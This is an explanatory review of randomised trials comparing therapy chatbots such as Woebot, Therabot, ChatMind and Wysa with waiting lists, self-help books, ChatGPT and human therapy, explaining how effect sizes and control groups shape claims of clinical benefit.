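# Therapy chatbots compared with human therapists: what trials show, and why similarity scores and ratings do not establish clinical benefit

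## Therapy chatbots and how the effect of therapy is measured

A therapy chatbot is a computer program that delivers psychological treatment or support through conversation, usually as text on a phone. Most address depression and anxiety, and most borrow their methods from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. They are appealing because trained therapists are scarce and expensive, and some people avoid therapists out of shame. Whether these programs make patients better is a separate question from whether they do so as well as a human therapist, and researchers have used very different kinds of evidence to study both.

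The idea of a therapy chatbot is about sixty years old. ELIZA, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, followed a script that turned users' statements into questions. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) dates the first empirical evaluations of CBT chatbots to 2015. Scripted products such as Woebot came before programs built on large language models, such as Therabot. One early Woebot trial enrolled 70 American college students for two weeks, and Therabot's randomised trial had 210 adult participants.

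### What the patient receives

In a course of CBT for depression, the therapist and patient first agree on the problem and what the patient wants to change. The therapist explains how mood, thoughts and behaviour affect one another. The patient then records moments when her mood dropped and the thought that came with each ("my friend didn't call back, so she must be tired of me"), and they weigh the evidence for the thought and look for a fairer interpretation. Therapists call this cognitive restructuring. In behavioural activation, the patient also schedules activities she used to enjoy and does them whether or not she feels like it. For anxiety, the central exercise is exposure, in which the patient deliberately enters a feared situation and finds out what actually happens. Patients do much of the work in CBT as homework.

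Courses of therapy are fairly short. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 333 depression trials, in which treatments of all types averaged 8.7 sessions. CBT is the natural example because researchers have studied it most, though *Efficacy of psychotherapies for mental disorders* (Cuijpers, 2026) reports that, for most disorders, there is no evidence that it works better than other therapies.

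In guided internet CBT, the patient works through the material online and a therapist responds to the homework in writing. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, tested a typical course of nine modules over nine weeks, with about one written message a week. Writing this feedback takes a therapist around 20 minutes per patient per week, and it is the part of the treatment developers would most like to automate.

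A rule-based chatbot delivers parts of such a programme from a script, a branching tree of messages that its developers wrote in advance. If a user types "I'll fail the exam and everyone will know", the software uses keywords or a classifier (a statistical model that sorts text into categories) to file the message under something like "predicting the worst". It then sends the stored reply for that category, perhaps a request to rate how likely failure really is. A clinician can therefore read every sentence a user could receive, but a message that fits no category gets a generic or wrong answer. Im and Woo put programs that combine scripted safeguards with such classifiers in a separate "hybrid" category, but they count as rule-based here if their wording is prewritten.

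An LLM counsellor generates each reply instead of choosing from a prewritten stock. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next. The developer supplies standing instructions ("you are a supportive CBT coach; ask one question at a time"), and the software adds the conversation so far. The model then computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, selects one, appends it, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The reply can respond to details no scriptwriter foresaw, but it can also contain false or harmful advice that nobody has read beforehand, so developers add filters and crisis protocols. The product may also change during a trial, as it did when Hlynsson and colleagues began with one OpenAI model and finished with another.

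### The questionnaires

Depression and anxiety have no blood test, so trials rely mostly on questionnaires that patients fill in themselves. On the PHQ-9, the usual questionnaire for depression, patients rate how often nine symptoms, such as "little interest or pleasure in doing things", have bothered them in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The total runs from 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 are the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression, and clinicians take 10 or more as a sign of probable major depression.

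The GAD-7 uses the same answer options and two-week period for seven symptoms of general anxiety, such as "feeling nervous, anxious or on edge". Its total runs from 0 to 21, with usual cutoffs of 5, 10 and 15 for mild, moderate and severe anxiety. For social anxiety, many trials use the SPIN, whose 17 items include "I avoid having to give speeches". Patients score each item from 0 to 4 for the past week, for a maximum total of 68. Oladejo, Ajele and Idemudia (2026), in *Psychometric performance of the social phobia inventory (SPIN)*, found that most studies place the cutoff for probable social anxiety disorder between 19 and 24. Pooled across studies, the SPIN correctly identified 81% of people with the disorder and 80% of those without it, which is good for a ten-minute form but well short of what a diagnosis requires.

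*Long-Term Outcomes of a Therapist-Supported, Smartphone-Based Intervention for Elevated Symptoms of Depression* gives two definitions of clinical improvement on the PHQ-9. Under the strict one, the score must halve and end below 10, and under the liberal one it must drop by at least 5 points. In *How much change is enough?*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) studied how much scores change when patients feel better. They interviewed 400 people in British primary care four times, two weeks apart, and compared the change in scores with whether each person reported feeling better, the same or worse. Among patients with moderate symptoms who felt better, scores had dropped by about 21% on the PHQ-9 and 27% on the GAD-7. The score change that best separated "better" from "the same" was roughly 2 points on the PHQ-9 and 1 to 2 on the GAD-7. On the PHQ-9, then, 2 points is about the smallest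 drop that patients notice, and 5 points is a common threshold for clinical improvement.

The SPIN has no equally familiar figure. For a sense of scale, Hlynsson and colleagues set 3.32 points as the largest shortfall they would accept when testing whether one kind of feedback was no worse than another.

### Separating the treatment from everything else

The 2-point and 5-point marks on the PHQ-9 describe one person's change over time. Researchers running a trial have the harder task of estimating how much of the change the treatment caused.

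In a hypothetical trial, 100 people with an average PHQ-9 score of 15 enrol. Fifty use a chatbot for eight weeks, and the other fifty, the control group, do not. At the end, the chatbot group averages 10 and the control group 11. The chatbot group's within-group change is 5 points, which meets the lenient threshold for clinical improvement, and a company that had no control group could truthfully advertise that change. But the control group improved by 4 points without the chatbot, so only the between-group effect of 1 point can be attributed to the treatment.

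Control groups improve partly because people tend to sign up for a trial when they feel unusually bad, and such spells tend to pass. Some participants also start medication or talk to a friend. In the study by Kounali and colleagues, which provided no treatment, even patients who reported feeling "the same" had somewhat lower scores at the next visit. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* cites a meta-analysis of supportive, non-directive therapy that attributed nearly a third of the observed improvement to spontaneous remission and nearly half to non-specific factors, such as attention and hope, that come with almost any treatment.

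The difference between the two groups' average scores measures the chatbot's effect only if the groups would have fared alike without it. Each participant has two possible final scores, one with the chatbot and one without, and nobody can observe both. Randomisation addresses this by letting chance alone decide who gets the chatbot, so the groups do not differ systematically in severity, motivation or anything else, measured or not. The control group's average is then a fair estimate of what the chatbot group's average would have been without the chatbot. As Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Standardized effect sizes are far from “Standardized”*, the causal effect is then the difference between the two groups' expected scores at the same point in time.

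Dropout can bias this comparison. Suppose 20 of the 50 chatbot users quit early and improved by only 2 points, while the 30 who stayed improved by 7. The average over all 50 is still 5, which is 1 point more than the control group's 4. An analysis of only those who stayed would report a between-group effect of 3, triple the true figure, because it leaves out the chatbot users who improved least but keeps the whole control group. Intention-to-treat analysis guards against this by keeping everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the treatment. Researchers either keep collecting questionnaires from people who quit or estimate the missing scores. Those estimates depend on assumptions that become less reliable when many people drop out.

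To compare trials that used different questionnaires, researchers divide the difference in means by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

d = (mean of control group − mean of treatment group) / standard deviation

This is the effect size, called d, or g when it includes a small correction for small samples. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the invented trial has a between-group effect size of 1/5 = 0.2. The chatbot group's within-group change, on the same scale, is 1.0. Readers who see a "d of 1.0" in an abstract need to know which of the two it is. Hlynsson and colleagues found that social anxiety fell by 1.08 standard deviations in patients who received AI-drafted feedback and by 1.31 in those who received human feedback, while the adjusted difference between the two groups at the end was 0.10.

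The estimated effect also has a margin of error due to chance. With 50 people per group, the 95% confidence interval around the hypothetical 1-point effect runs from about 1 point in the control group's favour to 3 points in the chatbot's, so such a trial could not distinguish a chatbot with no benefit from a fairly good one.

The effect size also depends on which standard deviation the difference is divided by. Some analysts use the standard deviation of patients' change scores instead of their final scores. If scores have the same standard deviation at the start and the end and correlate at r, the standard deviation of the change scores is √(2(1 − r)) times as large. At r = 0.8 that factor is 0.63, so an effect of 0.2 becomes 0.32 even though patients' outcomes are the same. Harrer and colleagues applied the different formulas to the same 395 trials of psychotherapy for depression and got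 pooled effects from 0.65 to 1.24. They recommend using final scores for both the difference and the divisor, which gave 0.78.

### How much human therapy helps

Claims about chatbots need a benchmark, and the best one comes from trials of therapy for depression. Cuijpers and colleagues pooled 333 trials, with 41,480 participants, that compared psychological treatment with a waiting list or usual care (whatever treatment patients would ordinarily get). They excluded treatments with no human support, so the figures describe therapy in which a person took part, if only to guide self-help. In *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression*, Plessen, Karyotaki and colleagues (2023) ran 4,281 meta-analyses on 415 trials, one for every defensible combination of inclusion rules and statistical methods, to see how much the result depends on the analyst's choices.

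| Between-group effect on depression (g) | Cuijpers and colleagues | Plessen and colleagues (averages) |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Against a waiting list | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Against usual care | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Only trials at low risk of bias | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| After correction for unpublished results | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Each figure in the left-hand column is a single pooled estimate, while each one in the right-hand column is an average over many different analyses. A conventional analysis of all 415 trials gives 0.72, close to the 0.77. The 0.18 comes from one method of correcting for unpublished results, which Plessen and colleagues suspect overcorrects. If the standard deviation is 5 PHQ-9 points, an effect of 0.63 is about 3 points more improvement than usual care achieves. Plessen and colleagues use 0.24, a little over 1 point, as the smallest worthwhile effect, and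 90% of their meta-analyses exceeded it. The invented chatbot's effect of 0.2 would be slightly below that threshold.

The within-group figures are much larger. In the trials of Cuijpers and colleagues, patients in therapy improved by 1.48 standard deviations, but people on waiting lists improved by 0.37 and people in usual care by 0.64. Symptoms halved in 39% of patients in therapy and 17% of controls. Therapy produced about 22 extra responders per hundred people treated, and about 60 did not respond.

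The measured effect of therapy depends on what the control group receives. Effects look largest against a waiting list, partly because people who are waiting improve unusually little, and *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* reports that they are smallest against active controls, where the comparison group also gets some treatment or activity. An effect of 0.6 against a waiting list therefore does not show that a chatbot matches therapists whose effect is 0.63 against usual care. The closer comparison is with the therapists' effect of 0.95 against a waiting list, and even that assumes similar patients and courses of treatment.

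### Three kinds of evidence

Patient outcomes are the most direct evidence of therapy's effect. Researchers measure symptoms before and after treatment, and in a controlled trial they also test whether patients ended up better off than they would have otherwise. Of the 14 outcome studies that Im and Woo reviewed, ten were randomised trials. The rest included a study of 4,517 paying users of the Youper app, whose depression and anxiety scores fell over four weeks. That study had no randomised control group, so it measured only the change within the group and cannot establish whether the app caused it.

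Similarity to human text is much easier to measure than clinical benefit. A researcher gives the chatbot a patient's message that a human counsellor has already answered, and software scores how closely the two replies match in wording or meaning. No patient needs to receive the chatbot's reply. The score measures similarity to one counsellor's reply on one occasion.

Ratings measure how good a reply or a whole session looks to a particular judge, who may be a clinician, a lay reader or another language model. Hlynsson and colleagues cite work in which experts rated a language model's behavioural activation as good as or better than that of human trainees. They also cite a study in which readers rated the same human replies higher once they learned that a human had written them.

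A reply can score well on ratings and similarity without helping the patient. For example, a socially anxious patient might write that she left a party after ten minutes because she had nothing to say, and a chatbot might reply that this sounds painful and that it is fine to leave when things get too much. A rater may find the reply warm, and it may closely resemble what a kind counsellor once wrote to someone else. But it also approves of avoidance, the habit that exposure therapy aims to break. To find out whether such replies help or hurt her, researchers would compare her SPIN score nine weeks later with the scores of similar patients who never received them.

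## Trials against a waiting list

The easiest way to set up such a comparison is to randomly assign people to get the chatbot now or in a month or two. Those who wait are the control group. Everyone eventually gets the chatbot, which makes the design easier to defend ethically, and the researchers don't have to provide a second treatment. The Therabot trial, the best-known trial of an LLM counsellor, used this design.

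### What a waiting list controls for

People on a waiting list live through the same weeks as the treated group and fill in the same questionnaires. A waiting list can therefore control for the natural course of an illness and for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad scores to drift back towards normal, according to *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies*. Both matter a good deal, and not only in depression. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites an analysis of three-arm trials that attributed 34% of the apparent treatment effect in phobia to spontaneous change. If the chatbot group still improves more than the waiting list, access to the chatbot was better than waiting, which is useful to know for someone who would otherwise go months without treatment.

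A waiting list does not control for placebo effects. People given a new therapy app expect to feel better, get regular reminders, and may feel that somebody is paying attention, while people on the waiting list have none of this. Participants know which group they are in and rate their own symptoms, so expectation alone can produce a difference in scores between the groups. A friendly app with no therapeutic content might therefore also do better than a waiting list.

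Waiting may also keep people from improving, perhaps because they take the instruction to wait literally and put off changing until the treatment arrives. *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* mentions a trial for smokers in which some control participants resented the wait and decided to quit later. Disappointment could also make symptoms worse, according to *How Placebo Needles Differ From Placebo Pills?*. But Cuijpers and colleagues suggest that people on a waiting list may be less disappointed than other controls because they know that treatment is coming.

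Cuijpers and colleagues used their 333 depression trials to examine why therapy shows larger effects when compared with a waiting list. Patients in therapy improved by similar amounts whatever the control group. The difference came mostly from the control patients, who improved less on waiting lists than in other control groups, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of therapy, the method of recruitment and other features of the trials. An earlier analysis by the same team put the gap between waiting and usual care at 0.29 standard deviations, about the same as the gap between antidepressants and placebo pills. Some of that gap is the benefit of usual care, which can include real treatment, so the figure doesn't measure how much waiting itself reduces improvement.

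Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, tested the effect of telling people they were on a waiting list. They recruited 185 problem drinkers through Toronto newspapers and sent all of them the same personalised feedback about their drinking. Half, chosen at random, were told that this feedback was the intervention. The others were told that they were on a waiting list, would get the intervention in four weeks, and would receive some information in the meantime.

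Four weeks later, the two groups did not differ overall on any of the three planned measures of drinking. But the label seemed to matter for people who had already started to cut down. Among them, those who thought they had received the intervention went from about 33 drinks a week to 15, while those who thought they were waiting went from about 36 to 21. Among people less ready to change, the label made almost no difference. Cunningham and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not fix an analysis plan in advance, so the subgroup result is suggestive at best. It is still relevant to chatbots, because people who answer an advertisement for a therapy app have presumably decided to do something about their problem.

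The bias may be smaller in chatbot trials. *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* notes that being told to wait may have less effect online than in person, and that taking part in a study often leads control participants to change more than they otherwise would. Nobody has measured the net effect for therapy chatbots. Given the depression trials, a waiting list probably exaggerates a treatment's benefit, but those trials don't show how much to subtract from a chatbot's result.

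### Woebot in 2017

The first well-known trial of a text-based therapy chatbot compared it with an ebook. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, recruited 70 students aged 18 to 28 through a university's social media pages. For two weeks, 34 of them had access to Woebot, a rule-based chatbot that taught CBT in short daily conversations. The other 36 got a link to a government ebook about depression in college students. The researchers were from Stanford and Woebot Labs, the company that made the chatbot.

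At the end, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on the PHQ-9 and the ebook group 13.7, a between-group effect size of 0.44. On the GAD-7, the Woebot group averaged 17.4 and the ebook group 16.8, with no significant difference. Among participants who completed the study, anxiety fell in both groups, so without the ebook group, readers could have attributed the Woebot users' improvement to the chatbot.

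An ebook is a slightly tougher comparison than nothing, but it provides much less attention than a daily conversation. Fitzpatrick and colleagues could not tell how many students had read it, and 31% of the ebook group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. The ebook also contained no CBT exercises, so they acknowledge that the trial could not separate the benefit of a conversation from the benefit of the CBT material. The trial ran for two weeks, which is too short to show whether any benefit lasts.

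### The Therabot trial

A team at Dartmouth College began developing Therabot, an LLM counsellor, in 2019 and fine-tuned it on therapy dialogues that experts wrote for the purpose. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports the first randomised trial of such a system. The trial began in March 2024, according to its registry entry, *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*.

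The researchers recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Each had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or was at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers placed each participant in one of these three groups and randomised within it, which kept the mix of problems similar in both arms. Therabot was given to 106 people, and the other 104 went on the waiting list.

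Many of the 210 participants had more than one problem. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the full paper, reports that 142 met the criteria for depression at the start, 116 for generalised anxiety and 89 for eating disorder risk. About 27% were already in other treatment, including 17 who had both medication and psychotherapy.

For four weeks, the app prompted the Therabot group every day to start a conversation. For the next four weeks, the prompts stopped, but participants could still use the app. On average, they sent 260 messages and spent a little over six hours using it. Staff checked the chatbot's replies after it sent them and occasionally stepped in, so the trial tested a supervised chatbot.

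The main outcomes were scores on the PHQ-9 for depression, the GAD-Q-IV for anxiety (a different questionnaire from the GAD-7), and a 0-to-100 scale of concern about weight. The changes in PHQ-9 scores and the effects on anxiety and weight concerns below come from the National Elf Service. The effect sizes for depression come from Campbell's review for the American Psychoanalytic Association, *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*

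| Therabot trial | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in PHQ-9, Therabot | −6.13 | −7.93 |
| Change in PHQ-9, waiting list | −2.63 | −4.22 |
| Difference between the two changes | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Between-group effect, depression (d) | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Between-group effect, anxiety (d) | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Between-group effect, weight concerns (d) | 0.82 | 0.63 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. The 3.5-point difference in depression is well above the roughly 2 points that patients notice. Only seven people withdrew or were lost over the eight weeks, which is very few for an online trial, so dropout is only a minor concern. On this evidence, people with access to Therabot did meaningfully better than people who had to wait.

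The size of the benefit is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for anxiety at four weeks runs from 0.38 to 1.30, and the one for weight concerns at eight weeks from 0.07 to 1.18. The effect sizes for depression also depend on which standard deviation is used to calculate them. A difference of 3.5 points gives a d of 0.85 only if the standard deviation is about 4.1, but the changes in PHQ-9 scores had standard deviations of about 6. Dividing by 6 gives effects of roughly 0.58 and 0.62. With the 5-point standard deviation from the earlier examples, the effect at four weeks is 0.70. The difference in points doesn't depend on this choice, so it is the safer figure to remember.

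It is also unclear how well the benefit lasts once the prompts stop. The National Elf Service, which reports each figure with its confidence interval, shows the effects on anxiety and weight concerns shrinking a little by eight weeks and the effect on depression growing slightly. Campbell gives the figures for anxiety and weight concerns in the opposite order, with the larger ones at eight weeks, and infers that the effects grew on all three outcomes.

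### The 51 percent

The most widely reported result was a within-group change. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reported that symptoms fell by 51% on average in people with depression, by 31% in people with generalised anxiety, and by 19% for concerns about weight and body image. A graphic dates these falls to eight weeks. The announcement mentions the control group but does not say how much it improved.

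The waiting-list group's improvement was large. If 7.93 points is 51% of the starting score, the Therabot users started at about 15.5 on the PHQ-9. Randomisation should have put the waiting list at about the same level, so its fall of 4.22 points was roughly 27%. People without Therabot therefore improved slightly more than half as much as those who had it, which leaves about 24 percentage points of improvement that can be attributed to the chatbot.

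The three percentages are still quoted without that context. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), a notice about the trial's senior author, repeats them without figures for the waiting list. Im and Woo's table of trials puts "51%", a within-group change at eight weeks, next to "d≈0.85", a between-group effect at four weeks.

### From better than waiting to as good as a therapist

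Some press coverage went further. MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* opens by claiming that well-trained bots can match or exceed the efficacy of human clinicians, but later explains that the comparison group received no treatment. Awesome Capital (2025), a blog, reposted a story from the medical news site Medscape under the headline "Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time". CTBH, a research centre at Dartmouth, posted an extract of the same coverage under the title *AI Therapist Matches Human Care in Groundbreaking Mental Health Trial*. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) accurately reported that Therabot was "more effective than a waitlist control".

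The researchers assigned no participants to a human therapist, so the trial could not have shown that Therabot matched one. They based the comparison on their reading of other trials. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, said in Dartmouth's announcement that the improvements were "comparable to what is reported for traditional outpatient therapy". This limited claim is fair because it refers openly to results reported elsewhere. Jacobson also suggested that such a program might match the best care now available, and do so in less time, a much stronger claim that the trial did not test.

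The researchers were more careful on other points in the same announcement. Jacobson said that "there is no replacement for in-person care", and Michael Heinz, the first author, said that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. In the summary of their paper, Heinz and colleagues call for future trials with an active control group and for comparisons with in-person therapy of similar length, which suggests that how the chatbot compares with a human therapist is still an open question.

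A table in Campbell lists Therabot's effect sizes for depression, 0.85 and 0.90, in the same column as 0.31 for antidepressants and 0.85 for psychotherapy in general. These figures do not establish that Therabot is nearly three times as effective as medication or at least as effective as a therapist. The psychotherapy figure comes from a synthesis published in 1980. Antidepressant trials usually compare the drug with a placebo pill, so their control patients have the same hope and attention as the treated patients, whereas Therabot's controls had neither a pill nor a chatbot.

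The trials pooled by Cuijpers and colleagues are a better benchmark, but they still differ from the Therabot trial in several ways.

| | Therabot trial | Human-supported therapy for depression |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults who answered online advertisements, many with several problems | Adults with depression; 24% of trials took only clinical referrals |
| Average severity at the start | About 15.5 on the PHQ-9 | 17.2 on the Hamilton scale, a clinician's rating |
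| Control group | Waiting list | Waiting list in 141 trials, usual care in 195 |
| Treatment | About six hours of chat, prompted for four weeks | 8.7 sessions on average |

Each of these can change the effect size even when the treatment works equally well. Patients with severe symptoms have more room to improve than those with mild ones. People who sign up for a chatbot study are probably comfortable with AI, and about 59% of the Therabot sample had at least a bachelor's degree, so they may respond better to a chatbot than ordinary clinic patients would. Timing also matters because control groups keep improving. People on Therabot's waiting list improved by another 1.6 points between the fourth week and the eighth.

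Matching the control group removes one of these differences. Against waiting lists, human-supported therapy had an effect of 0.95, so Therabot's published 0.85 to 0.90 looks close. With a standard deviation of 5 points, however, 0.95 would be about 4.8 points on the PHQ-9, compared with Therabot's 3.5 to 3.7. The chatbot therefore seems either about as effective as therapists or about a quarter less effective, depending on which standard deviation is used to calculate the effect size. This comparison is too imprecise to replace a trial against human therapists, though it can justify running one.

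### When the waiting list gets better

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list doesn't guarantee a favourable result. *Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026) compared two LLM counsellors with a waiting list in 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety, 34 in each group. One chatbot delivered CBT, including exposure exercises. The other delivered psychodynamic therapy, which helps patients notice feelings they avoid and patterns that recur in their relationships. Both ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a second AI agent checked each reply before the user saw it. Users had access at any time for four weeks.

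Social anxiety on the SPIN fell by 9.6 points in the psychodynamic chatbot group and 8.8 points in the CBT chatbot group, within-group effects of 0.79 and 0.72. The waiting list also improved, by 6.6 points or 0.54 standard deviations, and without that comparison both chatbots would have looked effective. At four weeks, neither chatbot reduced social anxiety significantly more than waiting did, with between-group effects of 0.43 for the psychodynamic chatbot and 0.18 for the CBT one. Neither group differed significantly from the waiting list on depression or general anxiety.

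Hlynsson and colleagues suspect that the weekly questionnaires contributed to the improvement. Someone who reports every week how often she avoids parties may start to notice the habit, and perhaps to resist it. The prospect of a new AI treatment may also have helped. The researchers describe these explanations as speculative. Regression to the mean could also account for part of the improvement.

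The trial was too small to show that the chatbots were useless. For the psychodynamic chatbot, the confidence interval at four weeks runs from an advantage of 12.7 SPIN points to a disadvantage of 2.2. Dropout weakened the evidence further. At four weeks, 22 people in the psychodynamic group and 24 in the CBT group completed the questionnaire, compared with 29 on the waiting list.

A month later the gaps had widened. The psychodynamic group now scored 7.9 points below the waiting list (effect size 0.65), and the CBT group scored 6.2 points below it (effect size 0.51). Only the psychodynamic group's difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggested that the benefit may have been delayed, because the chatbots taught lasting skills while the boost from weekly questionnaires faded.

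The significant result is weaker than it looks. These figures compare the groups' scores at follow-up, but the psychodynamic group had by chance started 2.3 points below the waiting list. Subtracting that difference leaves an advantage of about 3.0 points at four weeks and 5.6 at follow-up, slightly less than the 6.2 of the CBT chatbot, whose users had started level with the waiting list. By follow-up, only 20 of the 34 people in the psychodynamic group were still answering. The statistical model can correct for the missing answers only if the people who left resembled those who stayed in every way the model doesn't capture. The researchers also published no analysis plan before collecting data, and their stated method limited comparisons with the waiting list to the four-week mark.

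Hlynsson and colleagues still call the two chatbots "clinically potent tools" in their conclusion, citing the improvement within each group. Elsewhere they write that they lack the evidence to say either one works better than "the passage of time plus regular measurement".

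## Trials against active controls, and the pooled results

When the control group only waits, a chatbot's advantage could come from hope and attention instead of its therapy. Researchers can test this by giving the control group something too, which is called an active control. The trial then measures the effect of what the chatbot provides beyond what the control provides, so the result depends on which control the researchers choose.

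### What each control isolates

If the control group gets only information, as with the ebook in the 2017 Woebot trial, the trial cannot separate the benefit of the chatbot's exercises from that of its conversations. A self-help book with the same CBT exercises is a stricter control. Both groups get the exercises, so any difference should come from how the chatbot delivers them, with questions, reminders and replies to what the user writes. But a book provides little attention, and people who signed up for a new AI app may be disappointed to get a book instead.

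In a trial against usual care, the chatbot group normally gets that care as well, so the comparison shows what the chatbot adds to an existing service. A clinic deciding whether to buy one needs to know this. But usual care can mean anything from a single visit to a doctor to weekly therapy, and a chatbot can add less when that care already helps a lot.

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is the closest of these controls to a placebo pill. Users of either program write about their problems and get quick, friendly replies, so hope and attention should be similar in both groups. Any difference in their results should then come from the therapeutic design. However, a general chatbot may also give good advice. If both groups improve equally, both programs may be providing useful therapy, or both may be providing little more than attention. A third group with no chatbot can show whether users improved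 more than they would have anyway, but not whether therapy or attention caused the improvement.

### A chatbot against a self-help book

Liu and colleagues (2022) randomised 83 Chinese students to use either XiaoNan, a rule-based CBT chatbot from South China University of Technology, or a self-help book. They followed the students for 16 weeks, much longer than most chatbot trials. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, calculate that the chatbot group ended with depression scores 0.94 standard deviations lower than the book group's (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.46). They report the effect as −0.94 because lower scores are better, but in one passage they misread the minus sign as a poor result.

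The reported benefit over a book is large, but the calculation leaves out 8 of the 41 students given the chatbot and 12 of the 42 given the book, and the students knew which they had received. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) left the trial out of the pooled results in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* because the trial reported only a statistically adjusted effect, which they could not combine with the raw scores from other trials.

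### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 English-speaking adults recruited online to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, to ChatGPT, or to no treatment, with questionnaires only. The analysis covers the 147 who completed the first questionnaire properly and on time: 44 assigned to ChatMind, 60 to ChatGPT and 43 to questionnaires only. None was in psychiatric treatment.

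ChatMind is an LLM counsellor that follows solution-focused brief therapy, in which the therapist asks what the client wants to change and helps them find a small step towards it. Participants were supposed to complete three sessions a week for three weeks. The ChatGPT group had to use the ordinary app just as often, for at least ten minutes at a time, and talk to it about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot.

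| Comparison on the PHQ-9 | Extra improvement (points) | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatMind over questionnaires only | 2.67 | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) |
| ChatGPT over questionnaires only | 2.47 | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) |
| ChatMind over ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |

Both chatbots reduced depression more than questionnaires alone, by slightly more than the 2-point difference that patients notice. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire.

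The benefit over questionnaires is fragile. The questionnaire group was due to get ChatMind after three weeks, so it was effectively a short waiting list, with the same problems. Kuta and colleagues also tested eight planned hypotheses and corrected for the number of tests, since about one in twenty tests will look significant by chance even when there is no effect. ChatMind's effect on depression was still significant after the correction (P = .046), but only because they had planned one-sided tests, which can detect only benefit, not harm. A two-sided test would have given about .09. They did not correct the ChatGPT result, which was exploratory.

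Many participants also dropped out. According to the paper's text, 92 of the 147 completed the final questionnaire, but its participant table implies that only 71 did. Either way, the researchers had to estimate more than a third of the final scores.

The trial also does not establish that the two chatbots are equally effective. Kuta and colleagues designed this pilot to detect only a very large effect, of 1.24 standard deviations, so although it found no sign that ChatMind's therapeutic design helped, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The confidence interval for the difference between the chatbots runs from 2.6 PHQ-9 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's, and patients might notice a difference at either end. More people also completed all their sessions in the ChatGPT group (62%) than in the ChatMind group (39%), whose members had to enter a promotional code to get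 access.

Two earlier British trials used an even simpler control, the 1960s program ELIZA. They compared it with MYLO, a rule-based program that helps users work through a problem. Shao and colleagues pooled the two trials and found that MYLO users ended up slightly more depressed than ELIZA users, by 0.17 standard deviations. The interval runs from 0.91 in ELIZA's favour to 0.58 in MYLO's, so the pooled result does not show a reliable advantage for either program.

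### Wysa among patients waiting for NHS therapy

Wysa is an app that combines a chatbot with a library of prepared exercises and videos. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, offered it to patients in London who had referred themselves, or been referred by their doctors, to the National Health Service's talking therapies. They excluded anyone who scored above 15 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with the company that makes the app.

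The researchers randomly assigned 76 patients to Wysa or a control group in a 2:1 ratio, and lost 30 before the end. Over 12 weeks, PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 2.62 points among the 30 remaining Wysa users and 2.59 among the 16 remaining controls. After adjustment for starting scores, the Wysa group was 0.28 points worse off, with a confidence interval from 2.8 points better to 3.4 points worse. Anxiety fell by 2.3 points in the Wysa group and 3.7 in the control group. Neither the PHQ-9 difference nor the anxiety difference was significant.

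Most patients in Meinert and colleagues' waiting-list control group were no longer waiting for therapy. Patients in both groups averaged nearly six NHS therapy sessions during the trial. The trial therefore tested whether Wysa adds anything to human therapy, and it cannot show whether the app would help someone with no other treatment.

The study was also far too small to answer either question. The researchers calculated that they needed 393 patients to detect a difference of 2 points, and planned to recruit 480 to allow for dropout. Approval delays left them four and a half months to recruit, and only 99 of the 625 patients they invited agreed to take part. The confidence interval still includes a benefit of 2 points. Meinert and colleagues conclude that their study provides no evidence that Wysa treats depression, and add that the small sample may be the reason.

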